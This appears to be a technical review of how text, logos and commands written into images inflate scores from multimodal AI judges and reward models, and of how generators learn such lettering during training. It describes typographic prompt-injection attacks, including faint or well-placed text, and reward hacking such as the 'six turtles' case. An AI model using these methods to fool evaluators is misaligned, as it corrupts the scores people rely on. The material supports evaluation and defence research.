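FRAME has no control with unrelated text of the same length as the prompt. The closest is "Reference Image", but it is only two words long, in larger letters, and the researchers chose it because it might suggest that the picture is the correct answer. A full sentence covers more of the picture, so some of the difference between the prompt and "Reference Image" could come from the amount of text rather than its match with the prompt.

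The single-keyword comparison has the same weakness, but the keyword shares a word with the prompt. Hwang and colleagues used it in every domain except outdoor scenes, which have no main object to name. In the other four, it raised LLaVA-OneVision's scores by 0.17 points, compared with 0.88 for the whole prompt. For LLaVA-1.5, the increases were 0.18 and 0.75. A keyword such as "Cat" often names something already visible, whereas the whole prompt also gives the number, setting and action, the details most likely to be wrong. That would explain the gap, but so would the prompt's greater length. For GPT-4.1-mini, the keyword worked slightly better than the whole prompt.

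The paper calls the prompt overlay the edit with the most pronounced impact. Its effect is the most consistent, but not the largest for every judge. Boxes drawn around the main objects raised GPT-4o's scores by about 0.5 points in the four domains where the researchers used them, more than twice as much as the prompt did. Its score for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 2.05. Boxes also raised the scores given by GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and o3 more than the prompt did. Boxes contain no words, so judges can have weaknesses unrelated to text that are at least as large. Part of this rise may be deserved, if a box helps a judge notice an object it had overlooked.

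### Choosing the best position

For each judge and domain, Hwang and colleagues tried the text in five positions, the four corners and the centre, and reported the one that raised the average score most. They did the same with seven border thicknesses and sixteen brightness levels. Reporting the best of several attempts exaggerates an effect, because every average contains some random variation. If the text did nothing and the five results varied independently around the original score, at least one would exceed that score about 97% of the time.

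The researchers ran the same search with "Reference Image". Its best position raised the average score in only 26 of the 45 combinations of judge and domain, compared with all 45 for the prompt. For GPT-4o, even the best position lowered the score in every domain. The search alone therefore doesn't explain the results for the prompt. It may explain more of the borders' effect, since the researchers tried more settings for them.

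An attacker would also look for the best position for the text, so the search is a reasonable test of what a deliberate attack can achieve. It is weaker evidence about a generator that happens to draw the prompt somewhere in the picture.

The study reports no error bars, which matters most for the small effects. If the change in score had a standard deviation of 0.5 across pictures (an invented but plausible figure), the average over 100 pictures would have a standard error of 0.05, and GPT-4.1's gain of 0.07 points on animals could easily be chance. Over all 500 pictures, the standard error would be about 0.02, so the average gain of 0.10 would be hard to attribute to chance, although the search exaggerates it. The LLaVA gains are far too large to be chance.

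### Comparing two pictures and combining edits

Many evaluations ask a judge to choose between two pictures instead of scoring one. To test this kind of judging, Hwang and colleagues generated a second picture for each prompt with the same settings and had GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of the two or declare a tie. They ran each comparison in both orders because judges may favour the picture they receive first. Then they wrote the prompt on the pictures in the first set and repeated the test.

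In the people domain, the first set's share of wins rose from 19.5% to 27.0%, while the second set's fell from 25.0% to 23.0%. The other domains shifted less. In the indoor domain, the first set went from 31.0% to 33.5% and the second from 33.5% to 33.0%. The paper reports this as a reversed ranking, but with 200 comparisons per domain, the first set's lead of half a percentage point amounts to one comparison. In the animal domain, the first set rose from 10.5% to 13.5%, and more than three quarters of the comparisons were still ties.

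It is also unclear which edit the judge saw. According to the figure's caption and the appendix, it was the prompt overlay, but according to a footnote, it was whichever edit had raised scores most in each domain, which for this judge was usually the black border. Either way, both sets contain similarly flawed pictures, so the test shows that an edit can decide a close comparison, but not that a picture with one balloon and a caption can beat a picture with both balloons.

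Combining edits added little. The researchers tried all pairs and triples on GPT-4.1-mini and reported the best for each domain.

| Domain | Original | Best single edit | Best pair | Best triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Animals | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| Illustrations | 1.51 | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.54 |
| Indoor | 1.38 | 1.61 | 1.69 | 1.70 |
| Outdoor | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.80 |

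A third edit lowered the score in three domains. Indoors, the border alone raised the score by 0.23 points, the prompt alone by 0.15, and both together by 0.31, a little less than the sum of their separate gains. The prompt is part of the best pair in four of the five domains, even though the border alone raised the score more than the prompt alone in four. This suggests the border and the prompt work in partly different ways, although gains as small as 0.01 could come from choosing the best of many combinations.

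### Warning the judge

Hwang and colleagues tried three changes to the instructions, again only with GPT-4.1-mini. The first, a general warning, tells the judge to ignore superficial changes that don't affect how well the picture matches the prompt. The second, a specific warning, adds that someone may have altered the picture, and names and defines the edit. The third tells the judge to explain its reasoning step by step before giving a score. The table shows averages over the four domains other than outdoor scenes.

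| Instructions to the judge | Original picture | With the prompt | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.36 | 1.44 | 5.8% |
| General warning | 1.27 | 1.34 | 5.3% |
| Specific warning | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.4% |
| Reasoning first | 1.72 | 1.83 | 6.0% |

The general warning made almost no difference, much like the warning about typographic attacks in the SCAM tests. Reasoning raised the scores of all pictures but didn't change the gain from including the prompt in the picture. The scores from o3, which reasons by default, still rose by up to 13%, which also suggests that reasoning doesn't remove this gain.

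The specific warning worked much better than the paper's summary implies. Hwang and colleagues stress that the bias persists, and the border's effect was still 5.6%, but the prompt's effect fell by about three quarters. An evaluator could easily add a sentence about copied prompts to the instructions, though it would not help against an edit that nobody had anticipated. The test also covers only a judge whose scores rose little even without the warning. It is unknown whether such a warning would reduce the bias in LLaVA-OneVision.

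The same table helps address the doubt about the search for the best position. The researchers chose the positions using the standard instructions and kept them when testing the other instructions. If the original gain had been mostly luck, it should have shrunk whenever the instructions changed, but it stayed about the same with the general warning and with reasoning. This is only a partial check because the pictures were also the same.

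### A second test with far smaller effects

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the prompt overlay, one of several simple edits they tried, on 750 other DALL-E 3 pictures. They scored the pictures in six ways, including VQAScore, two checklists and FRAME's own instructions, and converted every score to a 0–100 scale.

| Model | FRAME's instructions, original | With the prompt | VQAScore, original | With the prompt |
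|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.8 | 85.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 80.0 | 79.4 | 67.4 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 88.1 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 80.0 |

Two of these models were also judges in FRAME, where, on the same scale, LLaVA-1.5-13B's scores rose by about 16 points and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's by about 4. Here, with the same instructions, LLaVA-1.5-13B's scores fell by 0.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B's rose by 0.1. Adding random noise to the picture changed the scores by at least as much (−0.6 and +0.8, respectively).

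The choice of pictures probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used ordinary pictures made from the prompts, while most FRAME pictures contain deliberate errors. A judge that already gives pictures 80 out of 100 has fewer faults to overlook. But high starting scores can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-OneVision started at 77 on this scale in FRAME and still gained 16 points.

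The form of the text differs too. Wang and colleagues laid the prompt over the picture as a translucent layer, which may be harder to read, and they don't describe searching for the best position. Either difference could reduce the effect. Putting the same lettering on both sets of pictures would show which explanation matters most, but neither study did this.

Adding the prompt to the picture raised the average score in 21 of the 24 combinations of scoring method and model, mostly by about one point or less. VQAScore rose more with the LLaVA models, by 7.9 points for the 7B version and 2.1 for the 13B version. A small shift inside the model can change VQAScore, but it may not change the rating a model gives when asked for one, because models tend to answer with one of a few familiar numbers. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, averaged about 89 under one rating method, and none of the simple edits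 moved that average by more than 0.2.

The checklist scores rose by only 0.5 to 1.0 points, which fits the idea that the answer to one narrow question can't raise the total much. But they started at 71 to 89, so this doesn't test how checklists score a badly mismatched picture.

Black borders raised the average in only 5 of 12 cases in this study, and never by more than 0.6 points. This adds to the suspicion that part of FRAME's border effect came from its search for the best thickness. Wang and colleagues tested borders only on the two 7B models, so the comparison doesn't cover GPT-4.1-mini, the one judge in FRAME whose scores rose more with borders than with the prompt.

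They also mapped which parts of the picture Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends to when it follows FRAME's instructions. Its attention moved to the overlaid text, and they concluded that the judge reads the text instead of comparing the picture with the prompt. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. A model can attend to text without scoring the picture higher for it, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score rose by only 0.4 points, far less than one would expect if it had ignored the picture.

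### Judges from late 2025

Neither study tests a prompt overlay on a model released after mid-2025. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, but only for pictures altered in other ways.

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a related task. Each judge receives a picture, a question about it and an answer, and scores the answer from 1 to 10. In one of the tests, the researchers added a strip below the picture and wrote the question or a keyword in it. The answer stays the same, so its score should too. They measure this stability as

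1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

where y is the original score and ŷ the score after the edit. The divisor is the largest change possible from y, so a value of 1 means no change.

The average stability was 0.874, which corresponds to a change of about 0.9 points for an answer that first scored 8. Stability was 0.933 for Gemini 3 Pro (a change of about 0.5 points), 0.908 for GPT-5.1, 0.903 for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 0.767 for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Newer and larger models seem steadier, but their scores still change somewhat when a picture has writing on it.

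The measure doesn't show whether the scores went up or down. Part of the change is also ordinary variation, since most of these judges score the same task somewhat differently each time. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically for judging, is an exception. Its scores showed no measurable variation between runs, so its stability of 0.864 in the 7B version and 0.942 in the 72B version should reflect the edit itself.

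Heavier visual edits had a larger effect than the text. When Lee and colleagues combined eight to ten changes, such as rotation, contrast and film grain, average stability was 0.835. The text in this task also has less power to sway the judge than a copied prompt, because repeating the question under a picture doesn't suggest that the answer is right. A prompt written on a generated picture describes exactly what the judge is supposed to find.

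### Trained reward models

A judge that follows written instructions is easy to set up, but developers who train generators often prefer a multimodal model tuned on human choices, such as HPSv3 or UnifiedReward-2.0. Ban and colleagues used a version of UnifiedReward-2.0 built on Qwen3.5-27B. It was trained on comparisons and individual ratings of text-to-image, image-to-image and image-to-video outputs. There seems to be no published test of either model on images with the prompt written on them.

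The results for untuned Qwen models are only a rough guide to how tuned scorers such as HPSv3 would respond. HPSv3 doesn't give its ratings in words, and the VQAScore results suggest that the same model can respond quite differently when the scoring method changes. Tuning could also have taught these scorers to penalise unrequested writing, as with PickScore and HPSv2. According to Ban and colleagues, the guidelines for HPSv3's annotators covered both appearance and faithfulness to the prompt, but that doesn't show how often the annotators saw a picture with stray writing.

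Tuning can also weaken a model's ability to check what a picture shows. On the tests of composition, position and counting in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, HPSv3 averaged 76.5%, against 89.4% for the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B. HPSv3 predicted human preferences better (66.8% against 56.6%). The paper treats Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's base model, but Ma and colleagues, who developed HPSv3, name the older Qwen2-VL, so part of the gap may come from the difference between the two base models.

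The researchers avoided this problem in a second experiment by tuning a small Qwen3 model directly on human choices, and they saw the same kind of loss. Changing fewer of the model's weights, or averaging the tuned weights with the original ones, did little to prevent it. Adjusting the probability that the model answers "Yes" preserved much more of its visual understanding but lowered preference accuracy by about two points.

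None of these tests involves writing on pictures, but the loss could make a prompt copied into a picture more effective at raising its score, just as poor counting could with PickScore and HPSv2.

The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who used a reward model called LLaVA-Reward to rate how safe pictures are. When they wrote descriptions of harmless scenes on unsafe pictures, the average safety score fell slightly, from 34.8 to 33.5 out of 100. However, LLaVA-Reward was checking the pictures against safety criteria, not against the words written on them.

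## Do watermarks, logos and written commands sway judges too?

Watermarks, logos and written commands can strongly sway models that classify pictures or answer questions about them, but few studies have measured their effect on scores. Unlike a prompt copied into the image, they don't name what the image is scored on. Watermarks and logos sway a model through associations it learned in training, while commands work because the model follows instructions.

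### Logos as shortcuts

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) traced which parts of two pictures make their vectors similar. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a text logo in the corner of both, while two encoders trained without captions relied on the trucks. The researchers attribute CLIP's reliance on the logo to its training on captions.

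They then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's vectors to tell eight kinds of truck apart. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they put a logo on every photograph.

A medical version of CLIP had the same weakness. A classifier built on it detected COVID-19 in X-rays with 88.6% accuracy but wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative scans from the more varied of its two sources. The encoder had treated scans of infected patients as similar because they had lettering on them that was unrelated to the disease.

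In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched for such associations among 87,000 logos, other graphics and pieces of text collected from the web images in CC12M. They looked for those that most often pushed a model towards a chosen wrong answer. The five tasks were to identify a person's gender, a person's age group, whether someone was smiling, the model of an aircraft and the country where a photograph was taken. An attack counted only if the model still classified the picture correctly with the same area covered, which rules out errors caused by hiding something important.

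The selected marks succeeded up to 90% of the time, and combinations of text and graphics came close to 100% in some cases. CLIP was the most vulnerable model, while SigLIP and LLaVA were moderately less vulnerable. Text worked best, followed by graphics containing text and then graphics without text.

The text results overlap with those from ordinary false labels. The researchers removed exact class names, but the effective strings for "senior" still included "senors" and "Retirement", which resemble the label in spelling or meaning. Graphics without words are a cleaner test of association. The search found red-and-white designs that recall the national flag for "Japan" and brown logos for "brown hair". These graphics had moderate success on their own.

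The success rates are for the best of 87,000 candidates, so an ordinary logo would probably have a much smaller effect. But Qraitem and colleagues measured the rates on new pictures, so the effects are not just lucky results from the search. The marks also raised the models' confidence in the wrong class. Confidence is closer to a score than a changed answer is, but CLIP's confidence in one label can rise only because the image's cosine similarity with another label has fallen.

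In the logo test closest to judging, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024), in *SLANT*, looked for logos that make content-moderation filters pass hateful memes as harmless. They tested three filters, each adding a small trained component to CLIP. As they added more logos, the accuracy of two filters approached 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, and those filters caught almost no hateful memes. The logos had no obvious connection to harmlessness.

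Like the LAION aesthetic predictor, this set-up puts a small trained component on top of CLIP. It shows that such a component can respond strongly to a mark that means nothing to a person. But the filters classify memes as hateful or harmless, and a logo that makes a filter classify a meme as harmless may not raise an image's aesthetic score.

Covering the logos restored more of the filters' performance than averaging predictions over several crops did, probably because cropping can cut out part of the meme. In the 2025 study, describing the added mark in the text prompt reduced attack success by up to 15%, but helped least against graphics without words.

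### Watermarks and aesthetic scores

Older tests suggest that watermarks lower the scores aesthetic scorers give. *An Universal Image Attractiveness Ranking Framework* (2018) shows that a picture's score falls with more watermarks, as it does with blur and noise. *An End-to-End Solution for Effectively Demoting Watermarked Images in Image Search* (2019) reports that the effect on one attractiveness model was too small to be useful. Its developers wanted watermarked pictures to rank lower in search results, so they trained a separate watermark detector.

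These results may not apply to CLIP-based scorers, which were trained on different data. Schuhmann (2022) reports in *LAION-Aesthetics* that the training data for the second version of the LAION predictor included 15,000 logos that people had rated from 1 to 10. They were added to help it judge pictures with "more or less aesthetic texts in them". The rest of the data was about 176,000 rated AI-generated pictures and 250,000 photographs from a contest website, so logos made up roughly 3% of the total.

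The predictor could therefore have learned that some lettering looks better than others, so a neat logo could raise a score and an ugly watermark could lower it. However, the ratings apply to pictures of logos, which differ from a landscape with a logo pasted over it.

Because the predictor is linear, its response to a mark has a simple form. If v is the CLIP vector of the original picture and v′ the vector after someone adds the mark, the score changes by

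w · (v′ − v)

where w is the predictor's learned set of weights. A mark can move the vector a long way and leave the score unchanged if the movement is at right angles to w. This is why CLIP's sensitivity to logos can't show whether an aesthetic score will go up or down. Measuring the change would take only a set of pictures with and without marks, but, as with copied words, there seems to be no published result for the LAION predictor, PickScore or HPSv2.

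*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* reports that many of the LAION pictures the predictor scored at 6.5 or higher came from websites where independent artists and photographers share or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. Pictures on these sites may often carry signatures or watermarks. A scorer or generator trained on this selection could learn to associate those marks with quality, but a count of websites can't show that this happens.

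Preference scorers seem to learn associations their developers didn't intend. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports signs of a bias towards attractive faces in scorers tuned on human preferences, with ImageReward less affected than others. It cautions that some of the edited faces may simply have been better pictures. Faces are also a more plausible source of bias than watermarks, because people are more likely to prefer a picture for an attractive face than for a watermark.

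Dataset developers still use dedicated detectors to find watermarks. Two detectors together flagged the 3.36 million pictures removed from *MONET* (2026), a large training set for image generators. Removing them gives a generator fewer watermarks to imitate, but it doesn't change how an existing scorer responds to watermarks.

In FRAME, the label "Reference Image" raised most judges' scores much less than the whole prompt did.

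### How often models obey writing in a picture

Researchers have mostly tested commands on models that answer questions. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked models about the type, colour, number and size of objects. They added text telling the model to give a particular unrelated answer, and counted a success only when the response matched that answer exactly. They then repeated the test with an instruction to ignore text in the image.

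The table shows how often the models obeyed, in per cent, averaged over six target answers.

| Model | No warning | Told to ignore the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | <1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 87 | 28 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 72B | 70 | 19 |
| InternVL 2.5, 38B | 13 | 3 |
| InternVL 2.5, 78B | 3 | <1 |
| Ovis 2, 16B | 43 | <1 |
| Ovis 2, 34B | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 3 |
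| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 | 30 |

The largest Qwen and LLaVA models followed written commands far more often than the smaller ones, but the largest InternVL and Ovis models followed them less often than the middle-sized ones. In the SCAM tests, larger models tended to be misled less often by false labels. A model that resists false labels may still follow commands, as GPT-4o did with almost a third of the commands here after resisting nearly all of the false labels.

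The smaller models may have had low rates because they could read the text but not follow its instructions. In a small test with a photograph of a tiger in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025), every model could report the added words when asked. Only the larger models followed a simple command, and only the GPT-4 models followed a harder one that required them to describe a different animal. Zhu links this difference to the ability to follow instructions, which tends to improve with size. The exact-match rule used by Cheng and colleagues may also understate the effect on small models, because it counts a model as resisting if it puts the demanded answer in a longer sentence.

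A model may also treat writing as part of the scene. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) put questions inside pictures instead of giving them to the model as text, and reports that models tended to describe the picture when no separate instruction told them to answer. This tendency could protect a judge from written commands, since its operator has already told it what to do. But the commands in the study by Cheng and colleagues often worked even though each model had a separate question to answer.

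Compliance also depended on the requested answer. GPT-4o gave one harmless answer in 60% of cases and another in 77%, but it gave two violent words in only 15% and less than 1%. Safety training may explain the difference, but if so, it would do little to protect an image scorer, because a high score is also a harmless answer.

### Faint text and warnings

Clearer text generally worked better. For one target answer, Cheng and colleagues found that increasing the lettering from the smallest size to the largest raised compliance from 52% to 91% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 2% to 69% for LLaVA-1.6-72B. Making the text more opaque had a similar effect.

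Text that people can hardly see can still sway a model. Zhu gave a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA model 500 photographs of cats and dogs and asked it to choose the breed from four options. Without added text, it got 91.0% right. When text at the lowest of three contrast levels told it to choose a particular wrong breed, it did so in 38% of cases. The figure rose to 65% at the middle level and 77% at the highest. These are the best results from several versions of the attack, so they show what a determined attacker could achieve. Someone checking the pictures quickly might miss the faintest text.

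Telling the model to ignore the text helped much more here than the warning about typographic attacks did in the SCAM tests. It stopped almost all compliance in the Ovis models and about 90% in GPT-4o, but less than half in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One possible reason it helped more is that a model can recognise a command and decline it, while a false label affects how the model identifies the object. The warnings were also worded differently, so these studies can't show whether that is the reason. FRAME's specific warning about copied prompts also worked fairly well on the one judge tested.

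An image judge can't ignore text that the prompt asks for, though. A better instruction would tell it to check the lettering but not follow any orders in it. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) suggests a similar rule for essay graders, telling them to treat everything between two markers as material to assess. We don't yet know how well such a rule works when the order is inside a picture.

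### From obeying a command to giving a higher score

None of these command tests asked a model to score a picture, and newer work on attacks through images has the same gap. *AVERT* (2026), a November study of a defence, counts forced replies, leaked queries, spam and unwanted actions such as deleting emails. No published work seems to measure how much a legible command raises a multimodal judge's score for a generated picture.

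The essay study measured scores, but only for text. Researchers inserted a command into school-leaving essays and had a language model grade them with no protection against such commands. Marks rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with gains from 2 to 16 points. The smaller gains don't necessarily show resistance to the command, because an essay that already has 25 points can gain only two.

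A similar effect on image judges is therefore plausible, but its size is hard to predict. A command in an essay reaches the model as text, like the grader's own instructions, while one in a picture passes through the image encoder. The judge is also told to give a number, which may make an unrelated answer less likely but wouldn't prevent a higher score.

Even rare obedience could matter, because a single success can turn a very low score into full marks. Suppose a judge gives a picture the score s out of 5, obeys a command to award full marks with probability p, and otherwise ignores it. The average gain is

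p × (5 − s)

In tests by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the original FRAME pictures an average score of 1.28, and the copied prompt raised it by 0.25. If obeying a written command meant raising the score to 5, GPT-4o would have to obey about 7% of the time to match that gain (0.25 / 3.72 = 0.067). Compliance rates from question tasks can't be used here, because a judge may obey more or less often than a model answering questions. The average gain would also be smaller, or even negative, if the judge noticed the command and marked the picture down for it.

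Judging from the scorers' designs rather than from test results, the effect of a written command should depend on how the scorer computes its score. With VQAScore, a command could change the score without changing the model's most likely answer. With a checklist, the same command is present for every question, so it could affect many of the answers. HPSv3 doesn't generate an answer, so a command could affect its score only by changing the model's internal features.

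These command tests use models from 2025 or earlier, and even *AVERT* uses open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from that period. Developers may have trained the leading models of late 2026 to resist commands in pictures, but whether they resist them when scoring images would have to be tested separately.

Images can also mislead judges without legible text. Wang and colleagues found that pixel changes too small for people to see can inflate scores for both quality and safety. Software that finds and removes writing probably would not fix this separate weakness.

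## How does a generator learn to write for its scorer?

In most of the tests so far, researchers added the text to the images themselves. A generator can also start adding text without anyone intending it, if its images are repeatedly optimized for higher scores. This happened as early as 2021, when people began using CLIP to steer image generation.

### Prompt words in CLIP-guided pictures

A popular early method, VQGAN+CLIP, joins CLIP to VQGAN, a network that turns a grid of codes into a picture. It starts from random codes and computes the cosine between the picture and the prompt. It then changes the codes slightly to raise the cosine, and repeats this many times. The method searches for one high-scoring picture without training either network. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022), the paper by the method's developers, credits Ryan Murdock with a very similar technique from the same time.

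The search often produced images with writing in them. When Azuma and Matsui used the prompts "peas", "corn" and "flower", the pictures showed both the objects and the words.

Materzyńska and colleagues measured how often this happens. They generated 1,000 pictures from single English words and 1,000 from random strings of letters, then ran OCR software on them. A picture counted as containing text if a detected word covered more than 10% of it and shared at least two letters with the prompt. Judging by the gaps they report between versions of CLIP, pictures made with ordinary CLIP contained text about 29 percentage points more often than those made with the version trained to ignore spelling. At least about 29% of the ordinary CLIP pictures must therefore have contained text, though two shared letters is a lenient standard.

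The generator produced lettering more often for random strings than for real words. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that this is because a random string has no visual meaning, which leaves lettering as the obvious way to raise the cosine similarity. The generator may also produce lettering when a prompt has a clear meaning that it can't draw, such as an exact number of animals.

### Six turtles

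The clearest case from training involves counting. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a two-stage reward. LLaVA first writes a short description of the picture, and BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, then compares the description with the prompt. They used the recall version of BERTScore, which finds the closest match in the description for each word of the prompt and averages the similarities.

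Given prompts of the form "n animals", the generator began writing the number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the lettering "sixx ttutttas", apparently an attempt at "six turtles". Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack on LLaVA. They show examples but don't report how many pictures carried text or how early in training it appeared. They also don't say what they asked LLaVA about these pictures, though their standard question was "what is happening in this image?".

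The lettering could have raised this reward in two ways. LLaVA might have described six turtles because of the lettering, or it might have mentioned that the picture had the words "six turtles" on it. Either description contains the prompt's words, and the recall version of BERTScore depends little on anything else in the description. The lettering might therefore have raised the reward even if LLaVA had always reported it as lettering.

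A reward that counts objects directly offers no such shortcut. In the Flow-GRPO study, Liu and colleagues ran an object detector on the pictures and used

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_gen is the number of objects detected and N_ref the number requested. Eight turtles instead of six earn 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, whatever is written above them, unless the lettering confuses the detector. With this and similar rewards for colour and position, the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on counting prompts rose from 50% to 95%, as measured by the same kind of detector. The generator trained on two to four objects, but its accuracy with five or six also rose, from 13% to 48%. The generator and the training algorithm differ from those in the turtle case, so the reward may not explain the whole contrast. Still, a generator evidently can learn to count when lettering earns nothing.

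### From stray letters to a habit

Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in steps (50 in the study by Black and colleagues). At each step, the network computes an average for the next, slightly cleaner version of the image, and the sampler draws that version at random from a bell curve around the average. These random draws let one prompt produce many different pictures, a few of which may contain marks that resemble letters.

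The scorer then rates the finished pictures. Training compares each score with the usual score for the same prompt, which gives the picture an *advantage*, positive if it did better than usual and negative if it did worse. In its simplest form, the change to the generator's weights follows

A · Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where A is the advantage, c the prompt and x_t the noisy picture with t steps to go. The gradient ∇ log p is the direction in which to change the weights to make the draw from x_t to x_{t−1} more likely. A positive advantage makes every draw that led to the picture more likely, and a negative one makes them all less likely.

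This update applies to the whole picture, so if a picture of eight turtles with lettering scores well, the update strengthens the turtles, the water and the lettering together. Over many pictures, the changes due to the water mostly cancel out, because similar water also appears in pictures that score badly. Lettering that raises the score appears more often in pictures with positive advantages, so it becomes more common. Once several pictures for a prompt contain lettering, the update will also tend to favor the clearer words if the scorer recognizes them better. The generator doesn't need any information about how the scorer works.

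The generator needs few examples to start the process. Black and colleagues generated 256 pictures per round of training. If one picture in 1,000 happened to contain useful lettering, one would appear about every four rounds, or about 50 in a run of 50,000 pictures.

What a generator learns from one prompt can also spread to others. Before training, the generator never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues thought that training on this prompt alone would probably not have helped, since there was no success to reward. The generator improved on it because pictures of other animals on bikes earned rewards. Lettering that is first rewarded in pictures of turtles could plausibly spread to pictures of wolves in the same way. Nearly all the pictures for prompts about animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes also became more cartoon-like, though nobody had asked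 for that style. One of the researchers' explanations is that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily.

### Why a small gain can be enough

Many recent training runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Liu and colleagues adapted for image generators. It generates a group of pictures for one prompt and computes each picture's advantage as

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

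In an invented group of four pictures, only the last contains text. The mean score is 0.6375 and the standard deviation is 0.048.

| Picture | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.60 | −0.0375 | −0.8 |
| No text | 0.62 | −0.0175 | −0.4 |
| No text | 0.61 | −0.0275 | −0.6 |
| Text | 0.72 | +0.0825 | +1.7 |

The picture with text scores 0.11 above the average of the other three. If the scorer hardly responded to text and all the gaps were a tenth as large, the scores would be 0.600, 0.602, 0.601 and 0.612. The standard deviation would also be a tenth as large, so the advantages would be exactly the same. Training would therefore reinforce text that adds about 0.01 as strongly as text that adds 0.11.

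The result is different if the pictures vary a lot in quality. Suppose the pictures without text score 0.31, 0.91 and 0.61, and the one with text again scores 0.72. The standard deviation is then 0.22, and the advantage of the picture with text drops to +0.4, while the best picture gets +1.3. A small inflation of the score therefore matters most when the generator's pictures for a prompt are about equally good or bad, as they might be if none of them shows the right number of turtles.

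If one picture in a group of G scores higher than the rest and the rest all tie, its advantage reaches the upper limit of √(G − 1), however small the gap. That limit is 1.7 for a group of four and 3.9 for a group of 16, so a rare picture with text is reinforced more strongly in a larger group. When most pictures carry text, the generator is instead pushed away from the few without it. For example, if three pictures with text score 0.72 and one without it scores 0.61, the plain picture's advantage is −1.7.

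Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this magnification an "illusory advantage" and show that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. They blame it for oversaturated colours in a generator trained on HPSv2 and unnaturally dark pictures in one trained on UnifiedReward. Neither case involved text, but the same arithmetic applies to any feature the scorer slightly favours. Black and colleagues also divided by the spread of each prompt's scores, but used a running record instead of a single group.

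To remedy this, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests leaving out the division and dropping prompts whose pictures all score about the same. Without the division, the push is proportional to the inflation.

Wang and colleagues instead have a model compare the pictures in pairs and use each picture's share of wins as its reward. If that model ranked the four pictures in the table in the same order as their scores, the shares would be 0, 2/3, 1/3 and 1, and the advantages would be −1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and +1.3. The best picture without text now gets a positive advantage, but the one with text still gets the largest. Neither remedy changes the scorer's preference for the text.

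### Gradients, sampled scores and selection

The turtle case used *policy-gradient* training, which needs only the scores of finished pictures. It works with any scorer, including one based on LLaVA's written descriptions or an OCR program, but it can't reinforce lettering until the generator produces a picture that contains some.

Developers can also send the scorer's gradient back into the generator, as Xu and colleagues did with ImageReward. Most preference scorers allow this, and it requires far fewer pictures, as Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) note in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The gradient gives the change in each pixel that would raise the score, so training can strengthen a faint stroke that slightly resembles a letter, even if no whole word has appeared by chance. VQGAN+CLIP uses the same kind of gradient, but to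 change one picture instead of a generator. A gradient may also favour pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person, so the result isn't necessarily legible.

Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that methods with direct access to the scorer's gradient are more prone to reward hacking. That may be true, but hiding the gradient is not much of a safeguard. The turtle lettering came from a policy-gradient method, which does not use the scorer's gradient, and the reinforcement-learning runs by Hong and colleagues produced distorted and duplicated objects with every reward they tried.

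*Best-of-n selection*, which keeps the highest-scoring of n pictures, leaves the generator alone. If a share q of the pictures contain text, and a picture with text always wins, the chance of selecting one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1%, the chance is 4% for n = 4, 15% for n = 16 and 47% for n = 64. Selection can make text much more common among the pictures that people see, but the lettering never becomes clearer than the generator could already produce. When selection stops, the share of pictures with text falls back to 1%.

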